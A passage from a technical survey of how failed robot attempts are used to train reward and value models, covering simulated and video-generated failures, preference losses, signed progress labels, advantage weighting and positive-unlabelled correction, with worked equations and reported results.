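|---|---|---|
| Collision | Turns off collision avoidance | Rises until the impact, then falls |
| Missed grasp | Shifts the point where the gripper closes | Rises until the attempted grasp, then falls |
| Dropped object | Adds random rotations while the arm carries the object | Rises until the drop, then falls |
| Jittery movement | Adds small random movements to the joints at every step | Rises, but with a penalty |
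| Recovery | Lets the robot collide, then plans a clear path | Falls at the collision, then rises again |

A shifted gripper may still catch the object, so the program checks whether the interference caused a failure. It counts a missed grasp only if the object has hardly moved, and a drop only if the robot first held the object well above the table. The simulator produced 12,481 accepted episodes, of which 2,303 were ordinary successes and only 255 were recoveries.

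The full dataset also includes real DROID episodes and attempts from two other simulators. On a progress scale from 0 to 1, the reward model's average error was 0.081 with failures in the training data and 0.131 without them. Failures make up more than half the dataset, so some of the difference may come from having more examples. The test labels follow the same rules as the training labels. On the real DROID episodes, the full model's error was 0.259, about three times its error on episodes from the main simulator.

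The model also helped in reinforcement learning on a real robot arm. Adding its scores to a reward for completing the task raised success from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. With ten trials per task, these are gains of only two and three successes.

The simulated categories cover physical mistakes, but none is a wrong object or a wrong destination. Relabelling complements simulation by adding these mistakes about what the robot should do.

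Earlier systems used a similar approach. AHA is a vision-language model trained to judge whether a step succeeded and explain why it failed, for example because the gripper had rotated to the wrong angle. Its dataset has about 49,000 examples. Liang, Lin and colleagues warn that a model trained on the failures in AHA or in FailSafe, another simulated collection, may learn to recognize signs of the interference rather than the failure itself. Such data also reflect the simulator's appearance and physics, which may be accurate for rigid blocks but poor for nuts or cloth, and they cover only the mistakes its designers chose.

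### Generating failures with a video model

A video model can start from real footage and so avoid the simulator's artificial appearance. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes Dream2Fix, a system that turns successful demonstrations into videos of failures. It finds the moment when the gripper opens or closes and changes the robot's actions around it. The gripper may close late, close too weakly, stay open or move to the wrong position. A world model then takes the changed actions as input and generates the video the camera would have recorded.

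The system can derive the correction from the change it made. If it moved the gripper two steps to the right, the correction is to move it two steps to the left.

Generated video can be physically wrong, so four checks follow:

- A vision-language model compares the clip with the original success and decides whether it shows a real failure without severe visual errors.
- A second network estimates the arm's movement from the images, and the system compares this with the intended movement.
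- A third check rejects clips that imply impossible joint positions or excessive speeds.
- The last one tracks points across the image to find objects that flicker or change shape.

Together they rejected 41.9% of the clips and left more than 120,000.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a vision-language model on the results. Its accuracy at telling success from failure rose from 56.7% to 95% on generated test clips. On 100 recordings from a real robot, which Li and colleagues describe as a failure test set, the fine-tuned model scored 82% and the starting model scored 93%. If nearly all of these recordings are failures, the starting model could have scored well by labeling almost everything a failure, but the fine-tuned model would still have missed many real failures despite its high accuracy on generated clips.

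It was better at its main purpose, suggesting corrections. On the real recordings, its correction score was 0.47 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for the starting model and 0.37 for Gemini 3 Flash. When a real robot carried out its suggestions, 46% of the failed attempts became successes, compared with 36% for Gemini's suggestions. Training on generated failures can evidently improve a model's corrections without improving its ability to detect whether a mistake occurred.

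Li and colleagues chose their four types of failure partly because current world models can produce them reliably, so the dataset lacks mistakes that are harder to generate. Training on successes can also bias the world model. If the gripper ends up holding the object in nearly every training video, the model may show a successful grasp even when the actions should produce a miss. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies this problem under the name "failure insensitivity" and uses further training to reduce it.

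*FailureGen* adapts its world model on failed attempts as well as successful ones, so it still needs some real failures at the start. It labels each generated video by the events visible in it, so a planned miss that turns into a successful grasp isn't labeled a failure.

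## Training targets and losses that use failed trajectories

A team that trains a reward model on failed attempts has to choose target outputs for them. In the eight-frame video in which the robot tips the cup early, the time label $t/T$ would give the last frame a 1 despite the spill. Labelling every frame 0 is also wrong, because the reach, grip and lift were as good as in any successful pour. The frame in which the gripper closes on the cup would then be labelled 0.25 in the successes and 0 in the failures. If half the attempts in the data are spills like this one, a model that minimises squared error predicts the average, 0.125, for that frame, so it scores the start of every good pour too low.

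Most methods use simpler human labels, such as which attempts failed or when an operator began to correct a mistake, instead of hand labels for every frame.

### Comparing failures with successes

Comparing two attempts only requires judging which was better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues built Robometer around this idea. It learns progress from successful attempts, with $t/T$ as the target, and learns from failed attempts mainly by comparing them with better ones.

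Its training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 trajectories from people and 21 types of robot. About 80% come from collections of expert demonstrations. Only 140,299, or 13%, come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are from simulators. So even this dataset, designed to include failures, contains fairly few real-world ones.

The team also used comparisons to train on recordings with unreliable endings. Operators often keep recording after the task is done, which makes $t/T$ too low at the moment of success. If this delay varied a lot within a source, the team used its recordings only for comparisons. For each other source, someone watched ten recordings and chose a cutoff, usually 80% to 95% of the way through, after which progress counts as 1. This took about two minutes per source.

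Each training example contains an instruction and two videos. Both videos have eight frames, so their length doesn't reveal which attempt was better. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}} .$$

The first part trains the preference. If $q$ is the probability the network gives to the first video being better, then

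$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \begin{cases} -\log q & \text{if the first video is better,}\\ -\log(1-q) & \text{if the second is better.}\end{cases}$$

The second part trains the network to predict progress on the first video. The network outputs a probability distribution over ten levels between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy compares this distribution with the label, and the distribution's mean is the progress score. The third part trains the network to predict, yes or no, whether the task is complete at each frame. It gives extra weight to the rarer answer because few frames show a finished task.

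A failed attempt without a progress label adds nothing to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}$, so the model never has to fit a made-up number for it. The pairs come from three sources:

| Pair | Better video | Worse video | Progress label for the worse video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different quality | A success, or the attempt with the higher human score | A failure or a weaker attempt at the same task | Usually none |
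| Different task | An attempt that matches the instruction | An attempt at another task | 0 throughout |
| Rewound | A clip played forwards | The same clip played partly or wholly backwards | Falls as the clip reverses |

Half of the different-task pairs come from a single dataset, so the model can't always use the background to tell the videos apart.

Robometer's network processes two videos together and outputs a preference between them directly, whereas the Bradley–Terry model computes the preference from the difference between two separate scores. Robometer's preference loss therefore doesn't force a failure's progress score below a success's. It can lower that score only by changing the parts of the network that the preference and progress outputs share.

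### What the comparisons and the failures each added

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained one version of their reward model on progress alone, another with comparisons but no failed attempts, and a third with both comparisons and failed attempts. They tested all three on recordings from six new setups at three universities, and ran a parallel experiment in the LIBERO simulator. There, all three versions learned from 1,709 demonstrations, the third also learned from 1,929 failures, and the test tasks were not in the training data.

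The main measure was Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

| Training | Tau, new real scenes | Correlation with time, new real scenes | Tau, simulation | Correlation with time, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
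| With comparisons | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

If there are no ties, the three results on real scenes mean that the models ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. The correlation with time on successful videos barely changed, so a team that looked only at that number would have missed the improvement. When each of the six sets of recordings counts equally, however, the progress-only model's correlation falls to 0.81, because it was only 0.20 on one robot. The comparisons may have helped with ordinary progress on that robot too.

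Comparisons that included no failed attempts produced more than two thirds of the rise in tau on real scenes. When another experiment removed one kind of pair at a time from the full recipe, tau fell from 0.64 to 0.59 without the different-quality pairs, to 0.56 without the different-task pairs and to 0.48 without the rewound clips. Artificially reversed video thus contributed more than failed attempts did. One likely reason is that only the rewound clips have falling progress labels, so without them the training data contains little direct evidence that a score can go down.

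The simulated gain from failures, from 0.74 to 0.92, looks larger but may overstate how much failures help. Adding them more than doubled the training set, and no version was trained with the same number of extra successes for comparison. The team also made the failures for both training and test tasks by replaying demonstrations with random noise added to the actions, so the model may have learned in part to recognise shaky movement. The gain of 0.10 on real scenes is better evidence that failures help with other kinds of mistakes.

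A version that scored each video separately and used the Bradley–Terry loss reached a tau of only 0.33 on the real scenes. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues suggest that processing both videos together works better because the network can relate details in one to details in the other.

The better rankings carried over to policy training. The team trained policies from scratch on two of the unseen simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with rewards from each of the three simulated versions. Policies learned fastest with the version trained on failures, needing between a quarter and half as much practice as policies rewarded only for finishing. The team chose tasks that policies could eventually learn from a finishing reward alone, so the experiment measured learning speed, not whether failures make a task learnable.

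The full Robometer model also helped on real robots. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, practice with its scores raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while practice with RoboReward's scores left it at 20%. In another experiment, which trained policies on a fixed mixture of expert and clumsy recordings, using Robometer's scores led to 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative. These experiments compare whole reward models, so they don't isolate the effect of the failures.

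A model seems to learn more from failures if it has already learned to rank attempts. Fine-tuning Robometer on the RoboFAC failure dataset raised its tau on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.80. Robometer's base vision-language model reached only 0.10 after the same fine-tuning.

Comparisons don't record how bad a failure was or when it began. For example, a pour that spills two nuts and one that breaks the plate may both rank below the same success. Differences in quality are also harder to learn than differences in task. On pairs of attempts from the new scenes, Robometer ranked the right one higher 97.6% of the time when they differed in task, but only 82.5% of the time when they differed in quality.

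### Letting progress fall within an attempt

A progress label that can fall deals directly with a failure that began well. A person scored the eight frames of the early pour as 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. The changes between frames are

$$+0.125,\; +0.125,\; +0.125,\; -0.1,\; -0.2,\; -0.2,\; 0 .$$

If these changes are used as the reward, the robot gains reward for the grip and the lift and loses it during the spill. The total is the last score minus the first, which is −0.125, so early progress can't make up for the spill. With $t/T$ labels, the total would be +0.875.

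Some models predict the change in progress directly. VLAC, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used for comparison, takes two frames and outputs a number from −1 to 1 for the progress between them. Swapping two frames of a successful video gives a negative example without new footage, but, as with rewinding, no frame shows a real failure such as a spill. VLAC's tau on the new real scenes was only 0.08. VLAC also differs from Robometer in its data and design, so this result isn't evidence against signed labels themselves. It does show that a model that can output negative numbers won't necessarily output them at the right time.

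Many successful demonstrations contain real setbacks, because operators miss a grasp or misplace a block and then try again. Qin and colleagues used these moments to train a value model called ReTVL. An annotator marks only the time $r$ when the operator begins the correction, because people may disagree about when the mistake started or when the recovery ended.

The method then divides the surrounding frames into periods before, near and after the retry:

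$$\begin{aligned}
\text{before:}\quad & r-\Delta_{\text{pre}} \le t < r-\Delta_{\text{near}}\\
\text{near:}\quad & r-\Delta_{\text{near}} \le t \le r+\Delta_{\text{near}}\\
\text{after:}\quad & r+\Delta_{\text{near}} < t \le r+\Delta_{\text{post}}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose an operator starts to regrip a spoon at second 20, $\Delta_{\text{near}}$ is 1 second, and the other two settings are 4 seconds. The model should score frames at seconds 17 and 23 higher than a frame at second 20. Scores should also fall during the earlier period, as the retry approaches, and rise during the later one.

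For a pair in which the moment $h^+$ should score higher than $h^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\,w\,\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{V(h^+)-V(h^-)}{k}\right), \qquad w = e^{-|t^+-r|/c},$$

where $t^+$ is the time of $h^+$, $k$ sets how sharp the comparison is and $c$ sets how quickly its weight fades with distance from the retry. A frame several seconds away may belong to normal work, so it counts for less. Frames outside these periods keep their $t/T$ labels if the attempt succeeded. The final frames of a failed attempt have the label 0.

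Qin and colleagues trained ReTVL on 30 annotated trajectories for each of four tasks. On separate recordings, it scored the moment before the mistake higher than the retry in 74.0% of comparisons, versus 29.6% for the value model trained on steps to success. On clean successes, its scores still had a correlation of 0.987 with time. The 74.0% somewhat overstates ReTVL's ability, because the loss trains it to make almost exactly the comparisons in the test.

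In another variant, the progress label fell by a fixed pattern around each retry to reflect the setback. This variant scored 48.6%. People usually know that a missed grasp makes things worse, which is all a comparison requires, but they have no good basis for choosing between a drop of 0.1 and a drop of 0.3. The $t/T$ labels were still useful, since removing them along with the success and failure labels lowered the correlation with time to 0.929.

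ReTVL assumes that every retry follows a setback and leads to a recovery, but some operators retry just to explore, and some retries fail. If a second attempt to grasp a spoon knocks it off the table, the loss still pushes the score up afterwards.

### Counting failure in the return

A value model can use one outcome label for a whole attempt because it predicts what usually happens next rather than measuring what the robot has done so far. If every frame of a success is labelled 1 and every frame of a failure 0, a model that minimises squared error learns the chance of success from each state.

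If 60 of 100 pours succeed and 40 spill, and the gripper closes on the cup in all of them, that state has a value of 0.6. A cup tipping over the bare table appears only in the spills, so its value is 0. The drop from 0.6 to 0 shows when the mistake happened, even though nobody labeled it. This works only if successes and failures look alike at first, so the background must not predict the outcome.

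Zero-or-one labels don't distinguish a quick success from a slow one. RECAP, the training recipe behind π*0.6, combines the step count with the failure penalty $C$ described earlier. The return from step $t$ of an attempt that ends at step $T$ is then

$$G_t = \begin{cases} -(T-t) & \text{if the attempt succeeds,}\\ -(T-t)-C & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

The size of $C$ determines how much speed a robot should give up for reliability. Take the earlier choice between a fast pour (10 steps, works half the time) and a careful one (20 steps, always works). If the steps in a failed attempt don't count, the two have equal value when

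$$-0.5\times 10 - 0.5\,C = -20,$$

which gives $C = 30$. With a smaller penalty the model still ranks the fast pour higher, even though its training data include every spill.

Amin and colleagues trained the value model with a cross-entropy loss to predict a probability distribution over 201 possible returns. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, not all of them successful. The robot then practised a particular task while people recorded whether each attempt succeeded. The team retrained the value model on all the data for that task, including the robot's own failures, and could repeat the cycle.

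To judge an action, RECAP compares the value before it with the value a few steps later. This difference, the advantage, is

$$A_t = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

for $N$ steps that don't end the attempt. If the model predicts 30 more steps and still predicts 30 after the robot has worked for 10, the advantage is $-10-30+30=-10$. The robot has wasted those 10 steps. If it makes a mess that raises the prediction to 50, the advantage is −30.

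The advantage can therefore identify bad moments in a successful trajectory and good moments in a failed one. Amin and colleagues show two selected examples. In the first, a robot eventually folded a shirt, but the advantage was negative where its left arm swung up and crumpled the folded cloth. In the second, a failed attempt, the robot opened a fridge and then tipped over a water filter. The low score in the retry test came from Qin and colleagues' reimplementation of this value model, so outcome labels alone may not be enough to locate small mistakes, at least with 30 trajectories per task.

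### Inverse reinforcement learning that moves away from failures

Researchers used failed demonstrations to infer rewards well before vision-language models became common. In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson proposed inverse reinforcement learning from failure. Their method describes behaviour by features, measurements such as how long a cup stays upright or how many nuts are on the table. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the method looks for a policy whose average features match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures.

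Let $\mu_k^{\pi}$ be the average of feature $k$ under the policy and $\mu_k^{F}$ its average in the failed demonstrations. The method adds a term to the usual objective,

$$\sum_k w_k z_k, \qquad z_k = \mu_k^{\pi} - \mu_k^{F},$$

which rewards large differences. The weights $w_k$ are learned, and a feature that separates good from bad attempts can have a strong influence on the reward. According to *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the reward has one set of weights for successes and another for failures.

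This formulation handles the good start of a failed pour well. Successes and spills both include one grip on the cup. A policy that matches the successes also grips the cup once, so $z_k$ is 0 for that feature and the failures don't discourage gripping. The number of nuts on the table differs between successes and spills, so the failures do affect what the policy learns about that feature. But someone has to choose the features, and if none measures spilled nuts, a spill and a good pour may have identical feature values.

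Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TW-CRL*, replaced the hand-chosen features with a neural network and used time to decide how much blame each state deserves. They define a trap state as one from which no action can lead to the goal, such as an object lying on the floor out of the robot's reach. The later a state comes in a failed attempt, the more likely it is that the robot is already trapped. They estimate that probability as

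$$w(t) = 1-\big(1-f(t)\big)^{t}, \qquad f(t)=\frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1},$$

where $f(t)$ is the chance that a robot not yet trapped becomes trapped at step $t$, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply that chance rises. The reward model then learns, by squared error, to output $+w(t)$ for states in successes and $-w(t)$ for states in failures.

With $T=8$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the weight is 0.06 at frame 2, 0.40 at frame 4, 0.93 at frame 6 and 1 at frame 8. In frame 4 of the pouring video, the cup is moving towards the plate, which also happens in successes. With equal numbers of successes and spills, the labels +0.40 and −0.40 average to 0, so the model learns to predict 0. By frame 6, half the nuts are on the table, which never happens in a success, so the label stays at −0.93. With three spills for every success, the average label for the harmless state in frame 4 is −0.20 instead of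 0.

The method can start with only successes and add failures as the policy produces them. On eight simulated tasks, it helped most where an early mistake could ruin the attempt. In a maze with hidden traps and a changing goal, its average return was 201, compared with 114 for the best of six other methods. In a task where a robot arm could push an object off the table, it scored −35, compared with −76. In a simple task of driving a car up a hill, where there are few ways to get stuck, it scored 94.2, compared with 94.0.

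Li, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the end of a failed attempt is only a rough sign of a trap. If a robot runs out of time with the object a centimetre from the goal, that position gets a label of −1, even though one more push would have finished the task.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "failure" differently. It infers a reward from pairs of language model answers, one from before the model was trained on human preferences and one from after. Its method, FA-IRL, treats a pair as a failure if the inferred reward ranks the two answers wrongly or scores them almost equally. Neither answer has to come from a failed task, so the method is closer to using hard negatives in robot data than to learning from failed attempts such as spills.

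FA-IRL adds a correction to the main reward, $R = R_D + R_F$, and trains the correction only on these difficult pairs. One version of the loss for a pair with the score difference $\Delta = R(\text{better})-R(\text{worse})$ is

$$\max(0,\; M-\Delta),$$

with a larger margin $M$ for difficult pairs. If the ordinary margin is 1 and the larger one is 2, a pair with $\Delta=1.2$ has no loss under the first but a loss of 0.8 under the second. Training therefore continues until the model separates the pair more clearly.

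Patel and colleagues prove that these stricter requirements leave fewer reward functions that fit the data, but this need not leave fewer possible rankings. Their reward is linear in its parameters, so doubling every parameter doubles every score difference without changing any ranking. Any reward that already orders all the pairs correctly can therefore meet a larger margin if its parameters are scaled up enough. The larger margin rules out more rankings only when something else limits the size of the parameters, such as the penalty Patel and colleagues place on the correction. A new kind of failed answer would add a comparison missing from the old data, which a larger margin can't do.

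### Letting failures shape the values but not the imitation

A failed trajectory can improve a value model but damage a policy trained by imitation. Imitation minimises $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which makes each recorded action $a$ more likely in state $s$, whether the action was good or bad. If the recording shows a robot turning into a chair, the loss makes that collision more likely.

*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two uses. The robot measures distances with a laser scanner and has to reach a target without hitting anything. A trained controller supplied 200,000 recorded steps in a simulated room, 90% from successful trips and 10% from trips that ended in a collision.

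The value networks learned from both kinds of trip, with a penalty for hitting something. The policy learned only from the successful ones, $D_{\text{success}}$, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_{\text{success}}}\left[e^{\beta A(s,a)}\log \pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage estimated by the value networks, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the advantage affects the weight $e^{\beta A}$. The collisions can still change the policy through this weight. If a successful trip passed very close to a table and other trips collided there, the value networks can assign a lower advantage to passing that close. With $\beta=1$, lowering the advantage from 0 to −2 cuts the weight from 1 to about 0.14.

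The researchers compared this method with three others in three simulated rooms. The table gives averages over the rooms, with the reported spread for collisions.

| Data for the value networks | Data for the policy | Collisions | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Successes | 10.9% ± 1.6 | 85.3% |
| Successes | Successes | 12.3% ± 2.7 | 83.3% |
| None (plain imitation) | Successes | 13.1% ± 3.7 | 82.2% |
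| Both | Both | 14.8% ± 3.0 | 80.8% |

The order fits the argument, and the separated method had the fewest collisions in every room. But its lead over training on successes alone is 1.4 percentage points, less than the spread of either result. The separated method also differs from the last row in both what the policy imitates and how many collisions the value training includes. It drew only 1.5% of its value-training examples from collisions, or about 4 in a batch of 256, while directly mixed data would contain about 26. The worst result may therefore come partly from too many collisions in the value training, not only from the policy imitating them.

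Leaving out every failed trajectory discards good actions, because a robot may drive well for 20 seconds before it hits a chair. If only one attempt in five succeeds, four fifths of the attempts go unused in training the policy.

Qin and colleagues' ReTVL uses a finer method, weighting short pieces of each recording by how much the value rises over each piece. A piece with an average rise gets half the maximum weight, and one at least two standard deviations below average gets none. On mistakes that people had marked, the average weight was 0.11 with ReTVL and 0.54 with the steps-to-success model. In 80 trials per method across four real tasks, policies succeeded 41% of the time when trained with equal weights, 63% with the steps-to-success weights and 80% with ReTVL's. The last two used the same data and weighting rule, so the improvement from 63% to 80% is good evidence that locating mistakes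 within an attempt helps the policy.

RECAP keeps all the actions and labels each one by its advantage. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the policy's input includes "Advantage: positive"; otherwise, it includes "Advantage: negative". The policy learns what people and robots did under each label, and at run time the team supplies the positive label. A clumsy movement can teach the policy what a negative action looks like without becoming its normal behaviour. Amin and colleagues preferred this to weighting, which discards or nearly ignores much of the data.

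With RECAP, π*0.6 more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. Its data also included corrections by human operators, so these gains can't be attributed to the failed attempts alone. The accuracy of the labels also depends on the value model. If the value model fails to detect a spill, the actions that caused it can be labeled positive, and the policy learns to reproduce them when conditioned on that label.

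## Wrong labels: hidden successes, hidden failures and noise

A team that trains on failures needs to know which attempts failed, but often doesn't. Laboratories keep thousands of attempts that nobody has watched, and any existing labels may come from a crude automatic check or another model.

### When the policy's successes count as failures

The simplest way to use attempts that nobody watched is to label every demonstration a success and everything the policy did a failure. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does this by training a network, called a discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. It then rewards the policy for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. VICE also treats everything the policy did as a failure.

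The assumption does little harm early on, when the policy almost never succeeds. But once the policy's successes look like the expert's, the discriminator can only separate the two by features unrelated to the task, such as the lighting (Xu and Denil, 2019, *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*).

Xu and Denil observed this in a simulated lifting task. GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on, but it rejected more and more of the held-out expert demonstrations. It also rejected nearly all the failures throughout, so a test on failures alone would have missed the problem.

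Suppose a team has 100 demonstrations of pouring and 1,000 unlabelled attempts by the policy, of which 300 succeeded. If good pours look the same whoever made them, the training data contains 400 similar successes, 100 labelled 1 and 300 labelled 0. The score that minimises cross-entropy for these successes is 0.25, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model would reject every good pour. Drawing training examples equally from the two sets, as in the VICE example, raises the score to 0.77. If the network can recognise the policy's attempts by their background, it can score the successful ones close to 0.

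### Subtracting the hidden successes

Positive-unlabelled learning treats the unwatched attempts as a mixture. Let $R$ be the score, between 0 and 1, and let $\eta$ be the share of successes among the unlabelled attempts. Write $\mathbb{E}_U$, $\mathbb{E}_P$ and $\mathbb{E}_N$ for averages over the unlabelled attempts, the successes and the failures. The loss from labelling everything in the mixture a failure has two parts:

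$$\mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-R)] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[-\log(1-R)] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_N[-\log(1-R)].$$

The last term is the loss on true failures, which nobody can compute directly without labels. Rearranging gives

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_N[-\log(1-R)] = \mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[-\log(1-R)],$$

and a team can compute the right-hand side, using the demonstrations for $\mathbb{E}_P$.

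Suppose the current model gives good pours 0.9 and failures 0.2.

| Unlabelled attempts | Number | Score | Loss per attempt if labelled a failure | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden successes | 300 | 0.9 | 2.303 | 691 |
| Failures | 700 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 156 |
| All | 1,000 | | 0.847 | 847 |

Without a correction, 82% of this loss comes from good pours and pushes their scores down. The demonstrations also score 0.9, so the correction subtracts $0.3 \times 2.303 = 0.691$ from the average of 0.847. That leaves 0.156, exactly what the 700 failures contribute.

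The full training loss adds the usual term for successes and stops the estimated loss on failures from going below zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[-\log R] + \max\!\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_U[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[-\log(1-R)]\big).$$

The limit matters because a large network can memorise the demonstrations. If the network scores every demonstration 0.999 and every unlabelled attempt 0.001, the estimate falls to about −2.07, although a real loss can't be negative. Without the limit, training would push the network to memorise even more.

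The correction also assumes that hidden successes look like the demonstrations. If every demonstrator pours with the right arm and the policy has learned to pour with the left, the subtraction doesn't correct for the successful left-arm pours, so the loss still counts them as failures.

### Choosing the share of successes

Someone has to supply $\eta$, and a wrong value distorts the scores. If $\eta$ is smaller than the true share $q$, and the model can tell successes from failures, the loss is lowest when successes score $\eta/q$. With $q=0.3$ and $\eta=0.1$, good pours score only 0.33. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the loss subtracts too much, and a model that gives successes 0.999 can score failures as high as 0.86 without penalty.

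Xu and Denil saw both effects in the lifting task. With low values of $\eta$ the discriminator tended to classify everything as a failure, and with high values it classified everything as a success. The best setting was 0.5. They kept $\eta$ fixed during training, although they note that it should rise as the policy improves.

A team can estimate the share of attempts that succeeded by watching a random sample. If 30 of 100 sampled attempts succeeded, the true share is probably between 21% and 40%. An estimate for a whole dataset may be wrong for individual tasks. In the recordings from Selvaraj and colleagues, 23.2% of policy attempts succeeded overall, but none did in the cable task. Applying the overall share to that task would treat some failures as hidden successes.

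### What the correction achieved

In Xu and Denil's experiments, the policy trained with the corrected discriminator came close to expert performance at lifting. At stacking blocks, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the expert's level. The methods did about equally well on a simple walking task.

They also used the correction to decide where an existing reward model could be trusted. They treated the states in that model's training data as positive examples and the policy's new states as unlabelled, and set the reward to zero wherever the discriminator classified a state as unfamiliar. This stopped some exploits, such as one in the lifting task where a policy trained without this check learned to drop the object and move the gripper out of the camera's view, which the reward model scored highly.

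In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) applied the correction to stored recordings, without having the robot practice further. Each of their four simulated manipulation tasks had 8,000 attempts, about a quarter of them successful. They used roughly one success in 16 as a demonstration and hid the labels of the rest. The table gives average returns for two of the tasks.

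| How the team assigned rewards | Slide | Stack a banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned classifier, no correction | 173 | 232 |
| Learned classifier with the correction | 214 | 257 |
| The simulator's true reward | 312 | 300 |

The correction helped, but most of the improvement on the sliding task came from replacing fixed labels with a learned classifier. That classifier trained on altered images and only half the unlabelled attempts, which made memorising harder. Żołna and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.5 throughout, so they used it as a tuning setting rather than an estimate of the success rate.

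They also tried penalising a classifier when it could tell demonstrations from other attempts by their first ten frames, before the robot had done anything useful. Any team can use those early frames to check its reward model. If the model can identify the demonstrations from them, it's using something other than the task.

Later methods use the same correction in different ways. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) first uses the corrected loss to find attempts that are almost certainly failures, then trains a second classifier with those attempts as negatives. Its results were not sensitive to $\eta$, which would remove a practical difficulty if it held on real robots. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) uses a corrected classifier to assign rewards to recordings of unknown quality, and *Reachability Weighted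 Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) extends the approach to policies that pursue many goals. The trusted set can be very small, typically 0.1% to 0.4% of the size of the mixed data in *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2023).

*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that the correction is unnecessary if the reward model is carefully regularised, because a policy performs poorly for most of its training and it is therefore reasonable to treat its behaviour as negative. This argument is strongest for a policy starting from scratch, and weaker for a robot that already succeeds half the time before reinforcement learning begins.

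### Recordings wrongly filed as successes

The opposite error labels failures as successes, often because the labels come from the robot's own success check. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) simulated a two-armed robot whose check used only joint movements. Of 500 cube-passing attempts that the robot had marked as successes, 47.6% had failed. For inserting a peg, the figure was 31.8%. Bedi caused these failures by shifting the objects and varying their friction, so the rates don't show how common the problem is on real robots.

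For these tasks, the final camera image reveals false successes better than joint speeds do. A classifier that used joint speeds caught 97% of the false successes with the cube but only 65% with the peg, while one that used the object's position and size in the final image caught 99% and 94%. The joint speeds of good and bad attempts also differed by only about 0.1%, which sensor noise on a real robot would hide.

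A recording can also pair a well-executed action with the wrong instruction. An imitation policy trained on it learns to associate the instruction with the wrong behaviour, and a reward model learns to produce false positives. For example, if a recording that only shows a bottle being picked up is labelled "put the bottle in the box", the reward model learns that picking up the bottle fulfils that instruction.

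In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) look for these errors by comparing recordings. To check a recording, their method finds the 30 others most similar to it, separately for each camera and for the joint data, and counts how many have each instruction. It also measures how close the recording is to the average for each task. It then combines the results, giving less weight to any source whose evidence is spread over many tasks. A recording labelled "place bottle in box" is suspect if most of the recordings similar to it are labelled "pick up bottle".

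Holk and colleagues randomly assigned wrong instructions to 30% of the recordings in two real-robot datasets. On the dataset with bottles and mugs, the method had an F1 score of 0.918, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its error reports that were correct. It proposed the right replacement for 97.9% of the errors it found. Random errors are easier for this method to detect, though, because a mislabelled recording's neighbours are mostly labelled correctly. If an annotator had mislabelled every recording of one kind, the neighbours would have the same error. A spill that looks much like a good pour could go undetected for a similar reason.

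Other methods discount doubtful demonstrations instead of correcting them. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) describes 2IWIL, which uses a few demonstrations of known quality to estimate the quality of the rest, then weights each by its estimate. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) reverses the positive-unlabelled method by treating the demonstrations as the unknown mixture and the policy's own behaviour as the known class.

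### Crude labels that are nearly right

Deliberately giving a whole dataset the lowest possible reward can help if nothing in it deserves much more. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Sub-optimal Data Pre-training. It works as follows:

1. Collect behaviour from a poor policy. In the main experiments this was 50,000 steps of random actions.
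2. Label every step with the minimum reward, $r_{\min}$, and train the reward model on these labels by squared error.
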